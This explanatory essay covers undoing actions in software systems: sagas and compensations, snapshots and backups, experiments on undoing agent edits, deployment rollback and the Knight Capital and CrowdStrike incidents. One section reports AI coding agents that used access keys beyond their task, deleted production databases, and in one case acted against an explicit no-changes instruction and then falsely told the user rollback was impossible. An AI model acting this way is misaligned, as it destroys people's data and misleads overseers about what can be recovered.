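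Choreography needs no extra service and has no single coordinator that can fail. But the rules of the saga are spread across its services. A programmer may have to read the code of every service that reacts to a refused payment to find out what happens after the bank refuses it. Microsoft therefore recommends choreography for simple sagas with few services, and a coordinator for complex ones.

Both designs have remedies for their weaknesses. *Accompanist* (2026) implements sagas in Choral, a language in which a programmer writes the whole exchange as one program and a compiler produces each service's part. This keeps the rules in one place even though no coordinator is running. If one service cannot commit, it rolls back its own transactions for that saga and notifies the others, which do the same. For orchestration, AWS's *Saga orchestration pattern* runs the coordinator on a workflow service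 that operates in several data centres, so losing one does not stop it. A coordinator crash is also less disruptive in a saga than in two-phase commit, because the trip's bookings stay in place until the coordinator restarts but block nobody who wants a different seat or room.

With events, a service might also commit its change and then crash before announcing it. The next service then never starts, and nobody receives an error message. The usual solution is an *outbox*, a table in the service's own database. The service writes the event there in the same transaction as the change, and a separate program sends it later. If that program crashes, it may send the same event twice, so the receiving service must handle duplicates.

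Airlines and hotels do not normally react to one another's events, so the trip program has to act as the coordinator itself and keep its own log.

### When a compensation fails

Formal accounts of sagas usually assume that compensations succeed. Korth and colleagues require a compensation to finish once it has begun, and the system resumes it after a crash. In *ACTA*, Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) describe sagas with exact rules about the order of events. One rule, "force-commit-on-abort", requires one transaction to commit if another aborts, so a compensation has to commit if its saga aborts. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theoretical work, found many different formalisms and no accepted standard theory.

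Requiring compensations to succeed does not guarantee that they will, since a service they depend on, such as an airline's cancellation service, may fail. Suppose a saga has to run five compensations, each with an independent 95% chance of success. The probability that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a travel site had to undo 200 such sagas a day, about 45 of them would remain partly in effect.

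Retrying helps if the failures are brief and unrelated. With one retry, each compensation succeeds 99.75% of the time and all five succeed about 98.8% of the time, which leaves two or three failures a day. But failures often have a common cause. If the program's network connection is down, all five compensations will fail, and so will an immediate retry. A programming error will make the same compensation fail every time.

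Garcia-Molina and Salem recognised that a faulty compensation leaves the system unable to finish the saga or abandon it. One remedy they suggested is for the programmer to supply an alternative version of the compensation that reaches the same result by a different method. For instance, if the airline's online cancellation service rejects a request, the program could send it to the airline's agents instead. The other is for a person to correct the fault, after which the system reruns the compensation and carries on. They admitted that relying on people is inelegant but defended it as practical, because the saga holds no locks and other transactions can continue during the repair. arc42 similarly advises retrying automatically first and calling an operator if the failure is permanent.

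In the trip example, other guests can book other rooms while a programmer looks for the fault, but the hotel's deadline for free cancellation may pass. In a sequential saga, one stuck compensation also delays all the ones after it. Garcia-Molina and Salem allow a saga to run some transactions in parallel, and the system can then compensate for one branch without waiting for another. A program that booked the car and the hotel in separate branches could cancel the hotel even if the rental company's system was down.

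Compensations are also easy to neglect, because they run only when something else has gone wrong. When Heisterberg and colleagues added compensations to a trip program with a payment and an email, it grew from 56 lines of code to 93. They did not find the extra code hard to write, but pointed out that programmers must update it whenever the main steps change and test it for every point at which the task can fail. arc42 recommends testing by causing a failure at each step and by delivering a cancellation before the booking it refers to.

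### How developers keep data consistent in practice

Sagas have not entirely replaced ordinary transactions in applications built from microservices, though design guides might give that impression. *Insights on Microservice Architecture Through the Eyes of Industry Practitioners* (Nogueira, Felizardo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53 people who work with microservices. Most preferred separate databases, for autonomy and scalability, but keeping the data consistent remained a challenge. One technique they mentioned was event sourcing, in which a service stores the full series of changes instead of only the latest values. In an earlier round of the survey, with 35 of the same respondents, many companies managed consistency in application code, an approach that includes sagas but is not limited to them. The paper also describes a continuing debate about whether to keep data in one central database.

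The survey is only a rough guide to the industry, because the researchers found most participants through social media and personal contacts, and 41 of the 53 responses came from Brazil. Nogueira and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 18 practitioners by Di Francesco and colleagues, in which 60% had kept their original database structures after moving to microservices. *Microservices in Practice* (2018), another survey of practitioners, confirmed that developers' challenges included complex distributed transactions, service faults and testing the whole system.

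Sharing a database reduces the independence that microservices are meant to provide, because a change to a shared table can affect several services at once. But two services that share a database can update an order and its stock record in one ordinary transaction, so the programmer doesn't need to write or test a compensation for that step.

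## Restoring a saved state: snapshots and backups

A saga's programmer has to write and test a compensation for each step. A program, or the person running it, can also undo a whole task without compensations, by saving a copy of the system's state (a snapshot) beforehand and restoring it if something goes wrong. If an agent renames 400 files, edits a configuration file and installs a faulty package, restoring the snapshot reverses all three changes, and nobody has to know what the agent did or in what order.

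Restoring a snapshot can undo mistakes that nobody foresaw, whereas a compensation runs only for a step that the programmer planned and the program recorded. If a bug damages a file without leaving any trace in a log, the snapshot still holds the file's old contents. Snapshots are especially useful with coding agents, which can often run any command on a computer. No programmer could write an inverse for every possible command, but restoring an earlier snapshot of the disk undoes any command whose effects stayed on the disk.

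A restore returns everything inside the saved system to its old state and changes nothing outside it. A colleague who fixed an unrelated file after the snapshot or backup was taken loses the fix, and a customer who received a mistaken email still has it.

### How a system takes a snapshot

Copying a large disk can take hours, and programs would keep changing it during the copy. Most systems avoid this with a technique called copy-on-write. The disk consists of small blocks, and the system works as follows:

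1. To take the snapshot, it marks the current blocks as belonging to it. It copies no data, so this is almost instant.
2. When a program later changes one of those blocks, the system first copies the old contents to spare space. Some systems instead write the new contents to a free block and leave the old one alone.
3. To restore, the system puts the old blocks back in place of the changed ones.

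If an operator takes a snapshot of a disk that holds 500 gigabytes, and programs change two of them in the next hour, the snapshot takes up about two gigabytes. The live disk and the snapshot share the other 498. This makes hourly snapshots practical, but a fault that destroys the disk also destroys its snapshots. A backup is a complete copy in a separate place. It takes longer to make and costs more to store, but it can survive the loss of the original.

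A snapshot may catch a database in the middle of a transaction. The restored database then repairs itself from its log, as it would after a crash. This works only if the snapshot captures the log and the main records at the same instant.

### Saving several machines at once

Capturing the same instant is much harder when the data is on several machines. Suppose one machine holds an account with 100 dollars and another holds an empty account. The first sends 30 dollars to the second while both are taking snapshots.

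| First machine saves its state | Second machine saves its state | Total after a restore |
|---|---|---|
| before sending: 100 | before receiving: 0 | 100 |
| after sending: 70 | after receiving: 30 | 100 |
| after sending: 70 | before receiving: 0 | 70, with 30 in transit |
| before sending: 100 | after receiving: 30 | 130 |

The last combination is wrong because the second machine has received money that the first has not yet sent. A set of snapshots is *consistent* if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The third combination is consistent, but restoring it loses the 30 dollars unless the message in transit was saved too.

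In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a way to take a snapshot of several machines without stopping them. One machine saves its state and immediately sends a marker to all the others. A machine that receives its first marker does the same. It then records any message that arrives from another machine before that machine's marker, because such a message was in transit when the snapshot was taken. The method requires messages between any two machines to arrive in the order they were sent.

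Machines can also take snapshots on their own schedules, but then restoring one machine may leave another with a message that the first has no record of sending. The second machine then has to return to an earlier snapshot. That may cause the same problem for the first, and so on, perhaps all the way back to the start. Researchers call this the domino effect. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides the methods into coordinated, uncoordinated and communication-induced ones. Communication-induced methods prevent the domino effect by attaching information to ordinary messages, which each machine uses to determine when it needs an extra snapshot.

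All of these methods assume that one organisation controls the machines, so they cannot undo the trip program's bookings with other companies.

### How much a restore loses

Suppose a travel site takes 120 bookings an hour. At 14:50 an agent overwrites the price of every hotel room with a wrong figure. The site continues to take bookings until 15:20, when the staff notice and close it. The site has hourly snapshots, but the one from 15:00 contains the wrong prices, so the staff have to restore the one from 14:00 and lose the 160 bookings made since then.

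Operators who keep the database's log as well as a backup lose less data, because they can restore the backup and then have the database repeat the logged changes up to a chosen moment. This is called *point-in-time recovery*.

| What the site kept | State it can restore | Bookings lost from before the error | Bookings lost from after the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nightly backup | 02:00 | 1,540 | 60 | 1,600 |
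| Hourly snapshots | 14:00 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| A nightly backup and the log | just before 14:50 | none | 60 | 60 |

If *r* is the number of bookings per hour, *h* the hours between snapshots and *d* the hours from the error until somebody stops the damage, a restore loses *r*(*h*/2 + *d*) bookings on average. At 120 bookings an hour, with hourly snapshots and a half-hour delay, the average loss is 120 bookings. Taking snapshots twice as often would reduce it to 90, while stopping the damage in ten minutes would reduce it to 80. More frequent snapshots can't recover anything that happened after the error.

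The staff could avoid losing any bookings by restoring the backup to a spare machine and copying only the hotel prices back to the live database. This is often the best option when the damage is limited and somebody knows where it is. However, a person has to work out what the agent changed, which a full restore doesn't require. The staff also still have to decide whether to honour the bookings of the 60 customers who booked at the wrong price.

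Old snapshots take up space, so operators delete them after a while. If a site keeps 24 hourly snapshots and discovers an error after 30 hours, all of them contain the error. A customer of Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, had a similar problem. In a support thread started by mycal2, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, Railway's staff explained that the customer's data had been deleted before the oldest backup was taken, so every backup held an empty database. Railway recovered the data another way, but the customer had already spent some time retrying a restore that could not have recovered it.

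### Undoing a mistake without undoing later work

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested whether undoing an agent's action also destroyed what other people had done afterwards. They were checking a scheme that sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are.

In the first experiment, the test software saved a copy of a text file, and then an agent edited the file. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the edit. The first restored the whole file from the copy. The second did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a *three-way merge*, used the copy to separate the agent's changes from later ones and removed only the agent's, provided the two didn't overlap.

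| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | original restored | original restored | original restored |
| Somebody edits another paragraph | later edit lost | nothing changed | agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Somebody edits the same line | later edit lost | nothing changed | nothing changed |

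The researchers used four versions of the file, with different characters and line endings, and got the same result each time. That gives 36 observations. In the other 12, the software could not save a copy, so it withheld the agent's edit.

Restoring the whole file always removed the agent's edit, but it destroyed later work in eight of the 12 cases. The cautious restore never destroyed later work, but in the same eight cases it left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. The merge needed a person in only four cases. These proportions depend on which situations the researchers chose to test, so they do not predict how often a merge would succeed in an office. A merge can also go wrong even when the edits do not overlap. If an agent renames a variable in one part of a program and a colleague then uses the new name in another, removing the agent's edit will break the colleague's code.

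The second experiment covered Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their files, and SQLite, a small database. Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 situations with two sets of test data each, for 32 observations. Two of the six tools only read data and changed nothing. The undo for each of the other four worked in simple cases but failed in others.

| Agent's action | How the researchers undid it | When it worked | Exceptions |
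|---|---|---|---|
| Record a new version in Git | move the history back by one version | an ordinary new version | lost Git's notes on a merge in progress; removed a colleague's later version and kept the agent's |
| Take a file off the list for the next version in Git | put the file back on the list | the whole file had been listed | listed the file's current contents when only some of its changes had been listed |
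| Create a table in SQLite | delete the table | an ordinary table | left an internal table behind if the rows were numbered automatically; deleted a row that somebody had added later |
| Change a row in SQLite | write the old value back if the row is as the agent left it | nobody had changed the row since | left a later change to the same row alone, so the undo did not take place |

In the last case the researchers also tried the database's own rollback command. It did nothing, because the tool had committed the change before the agent received a reply.

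The deleted table is the most worrying result. The undo returned the database to exactly its original state but removed somebody's new row, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking after a restore that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. In their tests, a guard that looked for later changes before deleting anything saved the row, and a similar guard saved the colleague's version in Git, but both left the agent's action in place.

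The same action can also be recoverable on one computer and not on another. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored an unsaved draft in an editor with formatting. When a page saved each keystroke to the computer, it recovered its draft in all three browsers. The browsers differed in their settings and in how the researchers controlled them, so the results are not a fair ranking, but they show that anyone who wants to rely on an undo should test it on the actual system.

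All of these experiments used small artificial examples chosen to test particular claims, and none of the later edits happened during a restore. The experiments are good evidence that common undo commands have exceptions, but not of how often people run into those exceptions.

### Messages that have already gone out

Suppose the trip program takes a snapshot at 10:00, charges the customer's card at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. An operator restores the snapshot. The charge is now missing from the program's records but remains in the bank's.

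Rollback-recovery research, the study of restarting long-running programs after a crash, calls this the *output commit problem*. A printer cannot unprint a page, and a cash machine cannot take back the notes it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues give the usual rule that before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state it is sending from. The trip program could take another snapshot just before charging the card. Alternatively, it could log every event since 10:00 that it could not reproduce by itself, such as a reply from the airline, and replay those events after the crash. Either way, it would resume just before charging the card instead of at 10:00.

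For the same reason, a participant in two-phase commit forces its prepare record to storage before voting yes. Under this rule, every message has to wait for a write to storage, which slows down a program that sends many of them. If the program crashes while sending a message, it still cannot determine afterward whether the message went out.

This rule was designed for recovering the latest good state after a crash. It does not help when the agent made a mistake before it sent the message. If the agent charged the wrong amount at 10:05 and the operator restores the state from 10:00, the charge will still stand, however carefully the program logged its events. The operator has to restore the program's own data and then compensate for the charge with a refund.

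An operator who restores a snapshot needs a list of everything the program has sent out since the snapshot was taken. If the list is in the database being restored, the restore will erase it, so it has to be kept somewhere the restore does not reach. The list is also useful to an agent that resumes from a snapshot, because without it the agent may repeat an action it has already taken, such as charging a card.

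### Cases in which agents deleted the data

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for bookings, payments and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the company's test environment, it ran into a problem with a password or key and decided to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key for managing web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and a single request deleted it, with no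 confirmation step.

The backups PocketOS relied on were also deleted. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that a copy stored with the original should not count as a backup. The newest backup he could use was three months old.

Restoring it showed both drawbacks of the method on the first morning. Three months of reservations were missing, so customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Stripe, the payment service, was still charging PocketOS's newer customers, whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane spent the day helping businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, which the restore had not affected.

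Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) treats the three months as permanently lost. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Crane's April 27 announcement that Railway had recovered the data, and adds that the recovery was "apparently in full". In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". Jacobs's version matches what Crane knew on the first weekend, so the later statements are probably more accurate. However, Crane confirmed only that the data had been recovered, not how much of it. The claim of a full recovery is Railway's, and the company had a reputation to protect. Even after a full recovery, any new bookings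 would have had to be combined with the recovered ones, because PocketOS's customers had been using the old backup since the weekend.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He says the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's control panel. Railway already gave people 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume through that panel, but deletion requests from programs took effect at once. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and also delayed the deletion of backups. A customer can now cancel a deletion within two days without restoring anything or losing later work.

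Keeping a backup out of reach of whatever might destroy the original is an old precaution, useful even when no agent is involved. Google's cloud service once deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund, including the copies in a second region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* reports that UniSuper avoided losing its data only because it had a backup with another provider. Copies that are continually updated to match the original protect against a broken machine, but a mistaken deletion usually erases them too.

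A case from July 2026 turned out less well. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a Reddit post by a developer who had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database management tool, that empties a scratch database before working in it, but gave it the address of the live one. The command reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated description that left out two of them. The agent reported the damage within minutes. Backups and other sources restored most of the data, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site. Nobody else appears to have confirmed the story, but the error is plausible, since the command worked as designed and only the address was wrong.

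On the same day, Madden (2026) argued in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that such disasters are failures of tools rather than of agents. Prisma sells database tools and was promoting a new version, so it had a reason to present the problem as solvable with better tools. Still, the PocketOS case supports part of the argument, since a 48-hour delay would have made the same request harmless.

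A backup can also fail when somebody needs it. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of the competition show *The Challenge* weeks before its release. An AI agent with access to the server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, which relies on a Swedish newspaper's sources. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage, which survived. TV4 blamed "the human factor" and not AI. These explanations are compatible, because a person presumably gave the agent its access and could have tested the backups by restoring one.

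People can also give up on a restore too early if they believe what an agent tells them about it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. It deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it also wrongly called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", three days before Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. A model can produce such a statement without checking any backup, so the only way to find out whether a restore will work is to try it, preferably on a spare machine where a failed attempt can't overwrite what is left.

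## Returning to an earlier software version: deployment rollback

Deployment rollback means putting the old version of the software back and leaving the data alone. When a new version introduces a fault, engineers can often use it to avoid the data loss of a snapshot restore. If a travel site releases a new version at 10:00 and its search page is broken, the staff can return to the old version at 10:40 and keep every booking made in between.

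A team can roll back a deployment without first diagnosing the fault, because the old version was working before the new one replaced it. But the data now includes records that the new version wrote, and other systems may have changed to work with the new version. The rollback is safe only if the old version can handle both those records and those changes.

### Making a release reversible

A large service runs the same software on many machines, and engineers rarely replace it on all of them at once. In a *rolling* release, they install the new version on one group of machines at a time while the rest continue to serve customers. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* gives 33% of the machines as a typical upper limit for each group. To roll back, engineers reinstall the old version one group at a time.

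A *blue/green* release makes the return much faster. The old version keeps running on one complete set of machines (blue) while engineers install the new one on another (green). They then switch customers' requests to green, and back to blue if something goes wrong. The drawback, as AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* points out, is the cost of running two full environments during the release. The two sets usually share a database, since customers expect to find their bookings after the switch. Returning to blue therefore restores the old code but leaves any new records in the database.

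Engineers can also limit the damage from a faulty version with a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first. *How Amazon deploys code*, a blog post by the software vendor Graphite, describes Amazon's "one-box" stage, in which the new version runs on a single machine or handles a small percentage of requests. Monitoring software automatically reverses the release if the results get worse.

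Suppose a large site handles 10,000 requests a minute, of which 0.2% normally fail, and a new version fails on 5%. The site sends 1% of requests to the new version and rolls it back if more than 2% of them fail over five minutes. In that time the new version handles 500 requests and fails on about 25, above the limit of ten. If the site had released it to everyone, about 2,500 requests would have failed in the same five minutes.

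A subtler fault could escape this check. If the new version fails on 0.4% of requests, the site should expect two failures in five minutes instead of one. A rule that reversed every release with two or more failures would also reverse about a quarter of sound releases by chance. The site would have to watch for longer or send a larger share of requests to the new version, and it would still miss a fault in a job that runs only at night.

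A *feature flag* is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off while the program is running. Staff can switch on a new price calculation for a few customers and switch it off again within seconds, without reinstalling anything or losing the other changes in the release. But the program has to contain both the old and the new code. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, more than most teams will test, so developers need to remove old flags and the unused code behind them.

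### When the old version cannot read the new data

Suppose version 1 of the travel site stores a price as "300", meaning dollars. Version 2 adds other currencies and stores "300 EUR". The site takes 120 bookings an hour, so by 10:40 there are 80 bookings in the new format. The staff then return to version 1, which fixes the broken search page. But version 1 can only read a price that is a plain number, so it fails whenever somebody opens one of those 80 bookings.

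A mismatch that produces no error can do more harm. If version 2 had stored prices in cents, it would have written "30000", and version 1 would have read this as 30,000 dollars. An automatic check on the failure rate would not have detected the problem.

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* calls changes of this kind the most common reason Amazon's engineers could not roll back. These changes affect messages between machines as well as stored records. In one example, servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. A developer changes the interval to ten seconds. During a rolling release, servers running the old version start closing connections to those running the new one, so the change is unsafe both to deploy and to roll back.

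Amazon solves this by splitting the change into two releases, which the article calls Prepare and Activate. The article's main example is a change of file format, but the method also works for the prices.

| Release | Formats it can read | Format it writes | What happens if the staff go back one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | old | old | |
| Prepare | old and new | old | version 1 can read everything, because no new-format records exist yet |
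| Activate | old and new | new | Prepare can read both formats |

The Prepare release would tolerate a ten-second gap between signals while still sending them every five seconds. The Activate release would then change the sending interval.

Staff can safely reverse either release on its own, but they cannot return to version 1 once Activate has written new records. AWS therefore waits between the two releases, usually for a few days, to make sure nobody will need version 1 again. Its engineers also check that every server has the Prepare release, because a deployment tool may report success once a minimum number of servers have it. They keep the code that reads the old format until they have rewritten every old record, which they call backfilling.

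Renaming a database column looks simpler, but it creates the same problem. If the staff rename `phone` to `mobile` in a single step, every server still running the old version fails as soon as it asks for `phone`. Applying Amazon's method, they would do the following:

1. Add an empty `mobile` column next to `phone`. The current version ignores it.
2. Release version A, which writes each number to both columns but reads only `phone`.
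3. When every server has version A, copy the existing numbers from `phone` to `mobile`.
4. Release version B, which reads `mobile` and still writes to both.
5. After a few days, release version C, which no longer uses `phone` at all.
6. After another wait, delete `phone`.

The staff can return from B to A safely because both columns are up to date. If they return from A to the original version, that version will update only `phone`, so they must repeat the copy in step 3 before trying B. They can return from C to B, but returning to A would show old numbers for anyone who changed theirs after C was released. Deleting `phone` is like the pivot step in a saga, because B would then fail when it tried to write to that column.

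Improving a name takes three releases and three database changes, which is a lot of work, so a team might sensibly keep the old one. A team that skips the intermediate steps usually has to take the site offline during the change. Researcher Tudor Dumitraș reports that incompatible changes to database structure and slow data conversions were the leading causes of planned downtime at Wikipedia.

Developers can test for these problems before a release, but the old and new versions have to run together during the test. AWS describes a fault that its tests missed because each service in the test environment had only one server, so the two versions never ran at the same time. Its engineers now install the new version on about half of the test servers, then on all of them, and then roll it back in the same way. At each stage, they wait until every background job has run at least once. *Upgrade failures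 in distributed systems* (2022), an engineer's conference talk, recommends running both versions together for as long as possible in tests, because a longer run is more likely to expose a fault.

### What causes upgrades to fail

The best evidence on how often mismatched formats cause upgrade failures comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*. They examined 123 failures in eight widely used open-source systems that store or process data across many machines. They randomly selected cases from resolved bug reports containing the word "upgrade", and at least two people investigated each one. They excluded faults that would also appear in a fresh installation of the new version.

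Incompatibility between the two versions caused 63% of the failures. Another 33% came from conflicts between the upgrade procedure and the system's normal work. For example, a file storage program might wait 30 seconds for a machine to restart and treat it as broken if the upgrade takes longer. Wrong settings and mismatched software libraries caused the rest.

Of the incompatibilities, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved network messages. Incompatible stored data therefore caused about 46 of the 123 failures. Some of these failures would not have prevented a rollback. In Mesos, for example, the new version crashed because a file saved by the old version lacked an identification number, but the old version had been using such files. In HDFS, a file storage system, a new version loaded an old record of the stored files without building an index it needed. It then saved the record in its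 own format without the index, and the next attempt to load it failed with all the files lost. Reinstalling the old software would not have restored the missing information. In all, 20 of the 123 failures lost or corrupted data.

Zhang and colleagues found that 67% of upgrade failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures of all kinds in an earlier study of a somewhat different group of systems. Among bugs whose reports showed when they were found, 63% were found only after the release. All the bugs could be reproduced with three machines or fewer, and nearly 90% needed no special timing, so fairly modest tests could have caught many of them.

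These figures do not measure how often rollback works, because the researchers excluded faults that lie only in the new version, which are the cases rollback handles best. They also note that users who solved a problem by returning to the old version may never have reported it.

A newer study, *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persists. It describes a tool that generates random commands, runs them on an old version, upgrades the system and looks for errors. An upgrade can take minutes, so the tool picks out the tests most likely to have stored data whose format has changed. The tool found 15 previously unknown format bugs in the latest stable versions of three systems that the 2021 study also covered. Developers have confirmed eight. Six of the 15 crash the whole group of machines, and four lose or corrupt data.

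### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

On August 1, 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of a faulty release. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

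Knight had written new code for a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router used the new code for orders that carried a certain flag. The same flag had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed from its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and did not retest the function. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete if anything activated it.

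Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The gradual release gave little protection, because the stock exchange program the code was written for did not begin until August 1. That morning, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades involving more than 397 million shares.

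While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and flagged orders kept arriving, so they began running it too, as the eighth already was. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, the rollback raised the share of flagged orders handled wrongly from one in eight to all of them. The SEC did not say when this happened or how much of the loss it caused.

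The staff had restored the earlier software, but the orders it received still used the flag with its new meaning. AWS's rule is that when a format changes, the programs that read it should be updated first, and during a rollback the programs that write it should be reverted first. Under that rule, Knight would have stopped setting the flag before removing the code that handled it.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have been even safer, and the staff could have done it without knowing the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect. It also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

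### CrowdStrike: a correction that crashed machines could not fetch

CrowdStrike makes a security program called Falcon, which loads early when a Windows computer starts. The company releases new versions of the program in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sends out small files of detection rules, and in July 2024 it did not release these in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

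According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Windows crashed because the definition of one type of rule listed 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value. A rule in the new file required that value, so the program read past the end of its list and caused the crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

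Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. A computer that had already crashed could load the bad file again when it restarted and crash before downloading the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised restarting with a wired connection, which reaches the internet sooner than wifi. Stanford University's *CrowdStrike Outage* warned staff that they might have to restart more than once. If that failed, somebody had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file, which could also require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Operators of cloud machines could restore a snapshot from before 04:09.

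By July 29, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its level before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation. The company had withdrawn the file in little more than an hour, but its customers took up to ten days to recover, and a few took longer.

A computer can avoid this problem if it keeps the previous file and returns to it automatically after a failed start, because it then needs no connection. Releasing an update in stages also helps, because fewer machines crash. If the first stage had included only 1% of the 8.5 million computers, about 85,000 would have needed repair. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its rule files in stages, with a waiting period at each, and lets customers decide when to install them. However, customers in the later stages wait longer for the protection against new attacks that the files are meant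 to provide.

### Rolling back or fixing forward

Engineers can keep the faulty version in service and correct it with another release instead of returning to the old version. They call this fixing forward, and it is similar to forward recovery in a saga.

Supporters of rollback emphasise speed and the danger of hurried repairs. Take the site where 5% of 10,000 requests a minute fail, this time with the new version released to everyone. A five-minute rollback limits the damage to 2,500 failed requests. If developers need an hour to find the fault, fix it and test the result, 30,000 requests will fail. Skipping the tests would mean releasing untested software during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues mention a case from February 2012, when a leap-day bug took down Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The upgrade its developers deployed to fix the problem was incompatible with a networking component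 and caused another three-hour outage.

Supporters of fixing forward reply that the old version may no longer work with the systems around it, as at Knight. A rollback also removes every other change in the release, which might include a security fix. And if a fault is found several weeks after release, rolling back may mean losing many later releases to remove a fault that a one-line change would fix.

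In its guidance on automatic rollback, AWS suggests that after one environment has rolled back, staff consider rolling back others that might have the same fault, even if customers there have noticed nothing. If the problem seems limited to one environment, AWS suggests waiting for a new release that fixes it. Staff should be able to compare the two versions' code and libraries before deciding.

| Situation | Better response |
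|---|---|
| The fault appeared just after a release, and nobody knows the cause | roll back, if the old version can read the new data |
| The new version has written records that the old one cannot read | fix forward, or convert the records before rolling back |
| Other systems now send data in the new form | fix forward, or roll back those systems first |
| The old version has a security hole that attackers are using | fix forward |
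| The fault is in code behind a feature flag | turn the flag off, after checking what the old code will do |
| The damage is growing quickly, and a rollback might make it worse | disconnect the service, then decide |

Rollback is the better default for a recent release because it works even when nobody understands the fault. The strongest objection is that the old version may not be able to read the new data, which is mainly a risk when developers have changed a format in a single step. Splitting the change into two releases removes most of that risk, but takes several days and extra work each time. This may not be worth doing for every change if a team is small and can tolerate an hour's outage. Such a team should at least know before each release whether it can go back, since it will have little time to check during an outage.

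## Actions that no compensation can reverse

Restoring a snapshot or an old version of a program does not recall the emails the program sent or reverse the payments it made. A saga can follow such steps with compensations, but some actions are *uncompensable*, meaning that no later action available to the actor can reverse or make up for their important consequences. Researchers disagree about which actions these are. Some include sending an email, while others reply that the sender can send a correction.

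### Gray's real actions

Gray divided the actions in a transaction into three kinds:

- *Unprotected*: the system need not undo the action, because it affects only something like a temporary file.
- *Protected*: the system can undo the action, and must do so if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database changes are of this kind.
- *Real*: nobody can undo the action. Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings.

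Gray illustrated the difference between reversible and irreversible actions with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur and followed the string back out. The string worked like a log because it let Theseus reverse his journey. It did not revive the Minotaur, which Gray noted was not a protected object.

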